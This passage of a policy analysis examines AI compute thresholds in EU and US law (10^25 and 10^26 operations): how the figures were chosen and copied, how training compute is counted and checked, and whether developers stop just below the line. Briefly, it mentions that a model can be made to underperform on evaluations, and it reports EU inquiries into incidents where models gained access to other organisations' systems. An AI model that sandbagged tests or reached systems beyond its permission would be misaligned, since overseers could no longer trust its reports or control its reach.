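OpenAI released GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, in March of that year. The company did not disclose its training compute, but *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The paper puts Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July, at 3.9 × 10^24. By these estimates, GPT-4 used about 2.2 times the European threshold and 22% of the American one, while Claude 2 was well below both.

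Two days after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that he knew of only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and "perhaps one or two other models" above 10^25. He thought the threshold was too high and wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

GPT-4's position relative to the two thresholds suggests how each might have been chosen. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A presumption at 10^26 would have covered none of the models known in December 2023, while one at 10^24 would have covered a second tier as well as the most advanced. Among powers of ten, only 10^25 separated the two groups. Dropping the business-user test may also have mattered. If either test was enough to classify a model, the November draft could have covered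 GPT-4 because of its business users. Without that test, a compute threshold of 10^26 would have left the strictest class empty until the Commission designated a model or someone trained one above the threshold.

The American drafters, by contrast, seem to have wanted a line just above every existing model, and 10^26 is the lowest power of ten that met that condition. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended the same figure on this ground in a letter that ABC News quoted. He called it a clear way to exclude models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm", and noted that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities.

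This reconstruction fits the estimates and the stated purposes, but no document confirms it. It also doesn't rule out a political motive in Europe. Hacker's list of models above 10^25 included no European models, so the threshold was compatible with what Germany and France were asking for. If the aim was to spare European companies, it may not have worked for long. In March 2024 Clark guessed that Mistral Large, a new model from the French company Mistral, had cost more than $10 million to train, which was about what he estimated a training run at 10^25 would cost.

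### The smaller numbers

The same laws and their supporting documents contain several lesser triggers.

| Text | Figure | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^23 operations | Reports on models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | Reports on computing clusters |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | A fine-tuned model counts as a new covered model |
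| EU guidelines of 2025 | 10^23 FLOP | An indication that a model is general-purpose |
| EU guidelines of 2025 | One third of the original model's training compute | A company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one |

The European Commission's consultation paper of early 2025 proposed a threshold of 10^22 for general-purpose models, and the final guidelines that July raised it to 10^23, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two versions. A recital in the December 2023 draft of the Act had described general-purpose models as having at least a billion parameters and training on "a large amount of data". Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 after about 1.7 trillion tokens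 and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. Either could count as a large amount of data, so the recital did not settle which power of ten to use.

Only two figures in the table are not powers of ten, and both concern changes to an existing model. The European figure is stated as a fraction. SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 is an absolute number, but it equals 30 percent of the bill's main threshold, and it similarly separated minor adjustments from changes that amount to a new model. The nearest powers of ten would have worked badly. With a fine-tuning threshold of 10^26, a developer could have doubled the compute of a model that had just crossed the main threshold without creating a new covered model. A threshold of 10^25 would have treated a 10 percent addition to that model's compute as a new model.

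*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international treaties, four of which specify thresholds. Every threshold stated in operations, or in operations per second, is a power of ten. The exception is a limit that counts chips, set at 16 H100s, which equals two standard servers of eight chips each.

Drafters therefore seem to use powers of ten when they are only estimating where danger begins, and other numbers when a threshold has to be set relative to something specific, such as another threshold or a piece of equipment. This suggests that a round threshold reflects how little its drafters knew. But the sample is small, and SB 1047's figure might have had some other origin.

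### From the federal order to the states

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the order's reporting rule, which covered any model trained using "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." The same phrase appears word for word in the California bill's definition of a frontier model, as given in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

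SB 1047 links the executive order to SB 53. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, little more than three months after the order. Newsom vetoed it that September, and Wiener then wrote SB 53. In January 2025, the Commerce Department also used 10^26 in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites as a source of the threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January, and the department announced in May that it would rescind the export rule. SB 53 became law that September with a threshold of 10^26.

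New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its definition combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and presented it as creating a common benchmark with California. Illinois's law also uses 10^26 operations. The number became more firmly established in state law despite losing its federal source.

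In California, the 10^26 threshold also stayed in SB 53 through heavy rewriting. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents, and none of them affected 10^26. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

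### Conspicuous number or copied text

Legislators may have kept 10^26 because companies, campaigners and other governments already expected it, as the theory of focal points would suggest. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". Critics also knew the number. ABC News quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if "ten to the 26th flops" turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer.

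ABC News described 10^26 as the number of calculations per second rather than the total, and the California committee's analysis of SB 1047 made the same mistake. A large 2024 cluster could perform 10^26 operations in a few months, while 10^26 operations per second would be a million times the speed at which the executive order required clusters to report. Both sources still gave the correct exponent, which suggests that the number had become a label that people could repeat without knowing what it measured.

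The other explanation is that legislative drafters reuse text. When they need a definition of a powerful AI model, they look for one that another government has adopted and copy the number along with it. This accounts for the identical phrase in the order and SB 53, including the reference to integer operations, which the AI Act lacks. It also accounts for the $100 million in New York, and Wiener could have carried the definition from one bill to the next.

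The European negotiations are the best available test of coordination between governments. In late November 2023 the draft AI Act already had the same threshold as the American order, so negotiators who valued a shared number could simply have kept it. They abandoned it within eight days, apparently because it did not catch the models they wanted. The treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also vary. They would cap training compute at 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27, and would begin to regulate at lower levels of 10^22 or 10^25. None uses 10^26. A treaty that bans training has a different purpose from a law that requires reports, so the drafters had reasons to choose different numbers. But people who set a threshold from scratch evidently choose a power of ten without converging on any particular one.

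Reuse of text therefore seems to explain the spread of 10^26 through American law better than coordination does, at least up to SB 53. New York's later amendments look more like coordination, with one state openly and deliberately matching another. Both explanations can be true, since a drafter may copy a definition without much thought and its familiarity may then discourage anyone from changing it.

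Drafting records could help show whether states chose 10^26 to coordinate with California or merely copied its text. Coordination would be more likely if a memo showed that officials preferred another number but rejected it because California used 10^26, or if a state wrote its own definition and still used that figure. Inherited details that serve no purpose in the new law would suggest copying. States' responses to a change in California's number would be even better evidence. States that value a common threshold should adopt the new figure, while those that merely borrowed the text would probably keep the old one until they had another reason to reopen the law.

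### The cost of choosing by exponent

A legislature that sets thresholds only at powers of ten can miss the level it wants by up to a factor of about 3.2. Between 10^25 and 10^26, the error is largest when that level is about 3.16 × 10^25, because 10^25 is too low and 10^26 too high by the same factor. If the legislature also allowed 2 and 5 times each power of ten, as many currencies do for coins and notes, the largest error would fall to a factor of about 1.6.

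A government that wanted to catch GPT-4 and its equals could have chosen 2 × 10^25. The EU chose 10^25, less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so its line would also catch models well behind the leader. In March 2024 Clark predicted that it would cover far more companies and systems than its drafters anticipated. A government that wanted to begin with GPT-4's successors could have chosen 3 × 10^25. The American order set its line at 10^26, so a model could have used four times GPT-4's compute without being large enough to trigger the reporting rule. Early in 2025, after the order was revoked, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* still identified no model above the line, although developers may have had to report larger runs that they were planning.

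Writing thresholds as exponents can hide the size of these differences. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) calls the American threshold "slightly higher" than the European one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents only three options, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, which it places below, at and above the frontier. Hacker likewise proposed lowering the European threshold tenfold.

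The coarseness matters less if frontier training compute grows quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, the leading developers' training compute increases tenfold in about a year and a half, and an error by a factor of three equals nine or ten months of growth. A legislature could reasonably decide not to argue over a finer choice, but only if it expects to revise its threshold every year or two. As of April 2026, the EU was still using its 2023 figure despite calls from experts and member governments to update it, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

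## What a fixed number does for enforcement

A compute threshold lets a regulator start enforcing a law before it has examined any models. The developer estimates the compute for a planned training run and compares it with the threshold. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission if the model will exceed 10^25 operations, and the Commission can check the figure or hear arguments against the classification. A fixed threshold makes most of these steps easier, but it doesn't determine which operations count toward the total.

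### From plan to notification

A developer's estimate of training compute improves as training approaches. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, describes a typical timetable. Three to twelve months before training, a developer knows how many chips it can get and roughly how large the model might be. One to three months before, it has a design and knows roughly how much data it will use. Two to six weeks before, small test runs make the estimate more accurate, and the developer commits its chips in the last two weeks.

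At the planning stage, the threshold helps mainly because it is sharp. An engineer can put 10^25 in a spreadsheet and see whether a proposed run exceeds it. Without the number, the developer would have to predict whether the finished model will match the best models on the market at that time. The threshold also has to be public, or the engineer couldn't use it, but its roundness makes no difference to the calculation.

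A sharp threshold is most useful to companies far from it. A developer whose largest run will use 10^24 operations can see without a legal opinion that this is a tenth of the compute that triggers the presumption. A developer at 9.5 × 10^24 gets less help, because its classification depends on how accurate the compute estimate is.

The EU's two-week notification period starts when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known" that it will. Although the threshold is exact, the moment when this becomes known is not. Erben and colleagues prefer the point at which the developer commits its chips, since by then the estimate is reliable and most of the money is still unspent. They also warn that some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and never make a single large commitment. The European Commission says that providers may have to notify once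 they can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". In a later dispute, an exact threshold at least lets investigators search budgets and chip orders for the date when it became known that the model would meet it.

Under California's SB 53, developers identify themselves by publishing the required transparency report when they release a frontier model, rather than through a notice of this kind.

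Publicity has a limited effect at this stage because, as Erben and colleagues note, developers seldom report their training compute. A journalist who knows the threshold may still have to rely on outside estimates to tell whether a company should have notified.

### Contesting the classification

A provider that wants to keep its model out of the EU's strictest class has to argue about capabilities, but the model's training compute still counts as evidence. The European Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore find it harder to rebut the presumption that the model belongs in that class than one whose model used 1.1 × 10^25. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the provider a draft of its decision, let it respond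 and give it access to the file.

The threshold also affects when the duties begin. If a provider crosses it and fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties date back to when the model first qualified. If the Commission instead designates a model because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. The difference is reasonable because the first provider could have compared its training compute with a published number. A provider whose model was designated for its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

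### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding

The general argument for using a number comes from the economic analysis of law. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a minimum tread depth for tires, before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides much of the content of a standard, such as a ban on careless driving, afterwards.

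A rule costs more to create than a standard, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, but it costs less to use. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to predict what the authority will decide, and the authority then has to decide each case. Rules are therefore cheaper when the same question comes up often. If a rule costs F more to create and saves s each time someone applies it, the savings cover the extra cost after F / s applications.

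Compute thresholds fit this argument imperfectly. Few developers have trained models near the frontier, so regulators have had few cases to justify the effort of writing a good rule. But every company that trains a general-purpose model has to find out whether the strictest duties apply to it, and most can do so quickly by checking the threshold. The rule probably took little effort to create too, since lawmakers picked a power of ten and gave no reason for it. But a rule made with little effort will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

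In the EU, rebuttal and designation can correct such errors. SB 53 provides neither, which makes it more predictable but leaves its errors in place until the legislature acts.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds depends on giving them a limited role. In their account, a threshold mainly shows regulators where large-scale risks may arise and makes companies spend enough on understanding those risks. They would also let it trigger precautions, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. On this view, a company whose model is wrongly caught by the threshold has to do some unneeded reporting and testing. That burden grows with every further duty that a legislature attaches to the number, so the argument is stronger for the 2023 executive order, which required only reports, than for a law that requires safeguards.

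A threshold of 80 percent on a benchmark could be as sharp, round and public as one of 10^25 operations, and a better guide to risk, but the score would come too late to serve as a first filter. Erben and colleagues add that scores change with the wording of prompts, and that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose.

A threshold in dollars would avoid some of these problems, since developers have to budget in advance. Erben and colleagues still prefer to count operations, because computing prices keep falling and there is no standard for whether a model's cost includes salaries and experiments. However, measuring training compute involves the same kind of accounting problem.

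### What counts as training

According to a recital to the AI Act, the total includes computation meant to make the model more capable before its release, whether the developer spends it on pre-training, on fine-tuning or on generating synthetic data. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Synthetic data is training material generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Developers now combine these methods in so many ways that the Commission has declined to give a complete list of what to count.

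Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training compute, which would have avoided much of the difficulty. They argued that scaling laws describe the effects of pre-training compute, so adding other kinds has no empirical basis. Fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would require repeated measurements. These were good reasons in 2024, but the proportions soon changed. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. They admit they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

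Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts can use far more compute than the adjustments. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

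Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation toward the training total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The computation used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games meets the second test, because the games depended on how well the program played at the time. Computation used to generate text that a different model could learn from equally well does not count. Erben and colleagues would also excuse providers from tracking small items in detail if these add up to less than 20 percent of the total.

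The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, draw some of these lines differently.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Counted, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Left out | Left out if other models could reuse the data |
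| Training a separate model that scores answers | Left out | Left out if that model no longer changes |
| Experiments that teach the developers something but add nothing to the model | Left out | Left out |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Left out | Left out unless the results feed into training |

Reward models, which score answers, are one kind of auxiliary model. Another is the "teacher" in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, even if much of the smaller model's ability comes from the teacher.

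Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, criticised such omissions in a 2025 essay written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, whose parent company has an interest in how these laws apply. The essay cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and needed only 3 percent of the compute used to train the original. It also cites Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls a relatively extreme case, because generating synthetic data for the model used about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

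The criticism applies only partly to the EU, which counts private synthetic data, and more fully to teachers and reward models. But counting the compute used to train them would create other problems. If one teacher trains ten smaller models, adding all of its training compute to each model's total would count the same operations ten times, and there is no accepted way to divide the compute among them. Erben and colleagues also mention UltraFeedback, a set of training examples produced with 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their compute. A developer who uses the data can't find out how much compute it took to train those models.

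### Two ways to estimate the total

Even developers who agree on what to count can get different totals. Erben and colleagues compared the parameter-based and hardware-based methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier research they cite found differences of up to a factor of two.

The formula based on parameters leaves out some operations, such as part of the work of relating words far apart in a long text. This usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The hardware method counts everything the chips do, but it requires an accurate estimate of how fully the developer used them, and it can't easily separate two jobs running on the same chip.

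Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Suppose the parameter method gives 9 × 10^24 for a model and the hardware method gives 1.4 times as much, or 1.26 × 10^25. The geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold even though the parameter estimate is below it.

The Commission accepts a single estimate with a 30 percent margin of error, so the true total may be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the reported figure. A provider could therefore honestly report slightly less than 10^25 operations for a model that used almost 1.3 × 10^25, or slightly more than 10^25 for one that used only a little over 7 × 10^24. Between those two totals, a model's classification depends partly on the estimate. The provider must use its best judgement and document its assumptions, so it can't subtract 30 percent from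 its best estimate.

Uncertainty about how to count training operations affects only models near the threshold. A developer that plans to use 10^26 operations will exceed the European figure by any reasonable method.

### One model on both sides of the line

Take again the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needs 9 × 10^24 operations to train. Now suppose that 1.5 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, written by an older model of the same size, and that the developer kept only one sample in five. The older model must then have written 7.5 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter, so (ignoring the cost of reading prompts) the synthetic data took

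2 × 10^11 × 7.5 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

| Method of counting | Training | Synthetic data | Total | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 9.0 × 10^24 | Not counted | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| Commission, data kept private | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Commission, data published | 9.0 × 10^24 | Not counted | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |

The discarded samples put the model over the threshold. If the Commission counted only the text that the developer kept, the synthetic data would add 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 9.3 × 10^24. The model's abilities are the same in every row of the table, but publishing the data would change its classification.

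Both methods are defensible, but the Commission's has stronger legal support. Erben and colleagues compare reusable synthetic data to text written by people, and nobody counts the work of writing that text as training compute. But they acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation, which supports the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission will follow its guidelines when it enforces the Act, so a cautious provider would notify it.

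The two approaches can differ by much more when a developer builds one model out of several. Suppose it trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 operations each and uses their parameters as the starting point for a larger one. The Commission would count the compute spent on all ten, or 2 × 10^25 operations before any further training. Erben and colleagues suggest using the largest of the ten figures, 2 × 10^24, because combining models this way doesn't necessarily produce new abilities. They concede that developers could use this method to hide compute, and that it may need to change if that happens.

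California's definition leaves similar questions open at 10^26, because it doesn't mention synthetic data.

### When another company modifies a model

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's development. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission set this threshold as a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. In 2025 it said that few modifications were large enough to qualify.

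A company can apply this test only if it knows or can estimate how much compute the original developer used. If it can't, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model in the strictest class, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The same modification to a model can lead to different duties, depending on what the original developer has disclosed. Suppose the original model used 3 × 10^25 operations and another company adds 5 × 10^24. If the company knows the original figure, it does not become a provider, because it has used only a sixth as much. If it doesn't know the figure, its 5 × 10^24 exceeds the substitute threshold, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission.

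### Checking a declared total

A regulator has to find out whether providers understate their compute and whether some fail to declare large runs. The Commission can ask for records from companies that have not notified it, because providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP must also document their training compute unless an open-source exemption applies.

The simplest check, suggested by Erben and colleagues, is to compare the two standard estimates with each other and with the energy used during training, and to treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This test is very coarse for such a sharp threshold. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations and declared 9 × 10^24 would be understating the total by a factor of about 1.7, but estimates made in good faith by different methods can differ by that much. Detecting the understatement would require detailed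 records.

Cloud companies have some of those records because they bill customers for chips and time. Their data can give an upper limit on the size of a training run without revealing how the model works. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe. Some developers are also part of the same company as their cloud provider or work closely with it, and a developer could divide a run among several clouds. To find undeclared runs, a regulator could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers or keep a register of large computing clusters. Both measures would need new legal powers or the cooperation of other governments.

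Another method estimates a model's training compute from its performance, using the scaling laws in reverse. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would attract an investigation. This could expose a company that had omitted most of its training from its declaration, but a company with better algorithms would look much the same.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. Because the threshold is precise and public, someone who has seen the training logs can recognise a suspicious declaration without judging how dangerous the model is. Under a standard such as "high-impact capabilities", the same employee would have to make a case that experts might dispute.

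### Enforcement since January 2026

The 10^26 threshold has made it possible to apply SB 53 without first settling which companies the law ought to cover. That question was still open in November 2026, nearly a year after the law took effect, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026). They describe a law that trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and gives government bodies a role in verifying companies' claims. Other choices they listed as open included how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

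The European Commission expected providers already training or planning models above the threshold on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. Its enforcement powers began a year later and allow it to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and mitigate that risk. A company's classification therefore determined which questions it had to answer. The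 AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the EU's requests for information went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests concern how providers carry out their duties more than whether the threshold classifies models correctly. More direct tests of the classification would be a ruling on a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption, the designation of a model below 10^25, or a fine for failing to notify.

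The first prominent dispute concerns the reach of the Act. In October, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, states that the two companies were among the recipients and that the requests concerned incidents in which their models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

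A compute threshold can't settle every question about whether the EU AI Act applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Even if a model was trained with far more than 10^25 operations, lawyers could still argue about whether the Act covers its behavior during a test.

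## The incentive to stop just below the line

A developer that can predict whether a training run will exceed a compute threshold can also shrink the run to stay below it. In the EU, a run just over 10^25 operations brings a company the same duties as one twice that size. If complying with those duties costs more than the extra compute is worth, the company has a reason to stop below the line. Economists have studied similar incentives in tax, labor law and car regulation, and their work gives some idea of how strong this incentive is and how hard its effects would be to detect.

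### Notches and bunching

Tax economists call such a point a notch, where a small change in behavior produces a jump in what a person or firm owes (Slemrod, *Buenas notches*, 2013). Most income taxes avoid notches by applying each higher rate only to the income above a bracket's boundary. But between 2006 and 2008, a self-employed person in Pakistan paid a single rate on all income, and that rate rose at each of 13 cutoffs. At 300,000 rupees it rose by 2.5 percentage points, so the next rupee of income added about 7,500 rupees of tax. Someone who earned 305,000 rupees therefore took home less than someone who earned exactly 300,000.

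Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistani tax returns, about a million a year. Self-employed people's reported incomes clustered just below every cutoff, and few fell just above it. Economists call this bunching.

To measure it, a researcher has to estimate how many people would have reported those incomes without the notch. Kleven and Waseem counted the taxpayers in each 100-rupee income bin. They fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from the cutoffs and extended it across the bins near them. If such a curve predicts 1,000 people just below a cutoff and 1,400 reported incomes there, the excess is 400. The same comparison gives the shortfall above the cutoff.

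A policy change supports the view that the notches caused the bunching. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose a second tax schedule without notches, and the bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared. The new schedule had kinks, where only the rate on further income changes, and these produced little or no detectable bunching.

Among taxpayers who would have taken home more by earning less, about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed did not respond to the notches. Kleven and Waseem found that people with experience of filing were less likely to make this mistake. An AI company has lawyers and months of planning before a large training run, so it would probably notice a notch that many Pakistani taxpayers missed.

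Bunching can reflect changes in what people report as well as in what they do. For wage earners, Kleven and Waseem attribute about two-thirds of the response to real changes in earnings and the rest to reporting. A compute threshold could likewise lead a developer to train a smaller model or to count its compute in the most favorable way.

### A model of one developer

A simple model shows which training runs a threshold would hold back. Suppose a developer gains a × ln(C) from a model trained with C operations, where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant. Every doubling of compute then adds the same value. Each operation costs p, so the developer's profit before any regulation is

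a × ln(C) − p × C

The developer adds compute until one more operation is worth what it costs, which happens when a / C = p. Total spending, S = p × C, therefore equals a.

Now a law sets a threshold T and imposes a fixed compliance cost K on any run above it. The developer had planned a run x times as large as T. If it stops at T instead, it gives up S × ln(x) of value and saves S × (1 − 1/x) in computing. It is better off stopping when

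K > S × (ln x − 1 + 1/x)

Suppose a run at the threshold costs $100 million, roughly what Clark estimated for 10^26 operations in 2024 after allowing for failures. A run planned at 1.2 times the threshold would cost $120 million.

| Planned size of run | Value given up by stopping at T | Computing cost saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × T | $10.5 million | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| 1.2 × T | $21.9 million | $20 million | $1.9 million |
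| 1.5 × T | $60.8 million | $50 million | $10.8 million |
| 2 × T | $138.6 million | $100 million | $38.6 million |
| 10 × T | $2,303 million | $900 million | $1,403 million |

A compliance cost of $2 million leads developers to keep a run below the threshold if they had planned to exceed it by up to about 1.2 times the threshold in total compute. At a cost of $10 million, this applies to runs planned at up to about 1.5 times the threshold. Developers with larger plans cross the line and pay. If every company behaved this way, models would cluster at the threshold, with a gap above it.

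A modest compliance cost (K) has this much effect because the last part of a planned run is worth barely more than it costs, so cutting it loses little. The loss grows roughly with the square of the cut. For small cuts, the held-back range therefore extends above the threshold (T) by a fraction of about √(2K / cost of a run at T), and quadrupling the compliance cost only doubles that fraction.

### What changes the result

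The compliance costs in the example are illustrative, and K should include everything a company loses by crossing the threshold. For a secretive developer, that could include the value of keeping its plans from a regulator or its safety practices from competitors. If compliance and lost secrecy together cost $50 million, the model predicts that a developer will stay below the threshold rather than train a run up to about 2.2 times that size. A duty that delayed a profitable release could cost even more.

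K may be small for established companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and that Anthropic said the requirements largely matched its own. A newcomer without a safety team would have to build one, but SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its more demanding duties, so a small newcomer's extra cost in California should also be limited.

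Cheaper computing also widens the range of planned runs that developers would be tempted to keep below the line, because the same compliance cost becomes a larger share of the cost of a run. Clark's method puts the cost of a run at the European threshold of 10^25 at about $10 million. At that price, a compliance cost of $2 million would hold back runs up to 1.7 times the threshold, and one of $10 million would hold back runs up to 2.7 times.

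Rapid growth in compute weakens this incentive for the leading developers. If a company's largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend up to 2024, its planned runs go from T to 1.5 × T in about three months. Some companies would skip that range entirely between one model and the next. And if most of the compliance cost is a one-off expense, such as hiring a safety team, a company that expects to cross the threshold next year only postpones the expense by stopping below it now. At 10 percent interest, postponing a $10 million expense for a year saves $1 million, which is enough to justify holding back only runs that would otherwise reach up to about 1.15 times the threshold.

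The model also assumes that a developer can stop at exactly the amount of compute it intends. A developer unsure of its total has to leave a margin, which makes stopping more expensive. If a developer had planned to use 1.2 times the threshold, stopping 10 percent below the line instead of exactly at it raises the loss from $1.9 million to $4.5 million.

The formula assumes for convenience that value rises with the logarithm of compute, and competition could easily make that assumption wrong. If most customers choose whichever model is slightly better, the last 20 percent of compute may be worth far more than the formula implies, and few companies would give it up. But capability can also come from computation that the legal count leaves out, in which case a company would lose less by stopping at the line than the formula implies.

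If developers respond only by training smaller models, the damage to the law is modest. With a compliance cost of $10 million and 2024 computing prices, California's threshold would effectively be about 1.5 × 10^26. A legislature that considers only powers of ten can miss its intended level by twice as much. Misreporting is more serious, because the model keeps all its capability and the regulator does not know to oversee it.

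### Workers, cars and chips

In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of the payroll, create a health and safety committee, and establish a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect of this threshold using tax records from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly with size, but in France there was a bulge starting at about 46 workers and a sharp fall between 49 and 50. The United States had no such bulge.

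Garicano and colleagues calculated from the shape of that distribution that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Only part of this loss came from firms that stopped at 49 workers. Larger firms also hired fewer people, and rigid wages turned some of the lost demand for labor into unemployment. The comparison with AI is limited because most of the French cost grew with each worker, whereas a safety framework costs about the same for a run of 2 × 10^26 as for one of 4 × 10^26. A fixed cost should produce a bulge of runs just below the line and a gap just above it, without shrinking the runs far above it.

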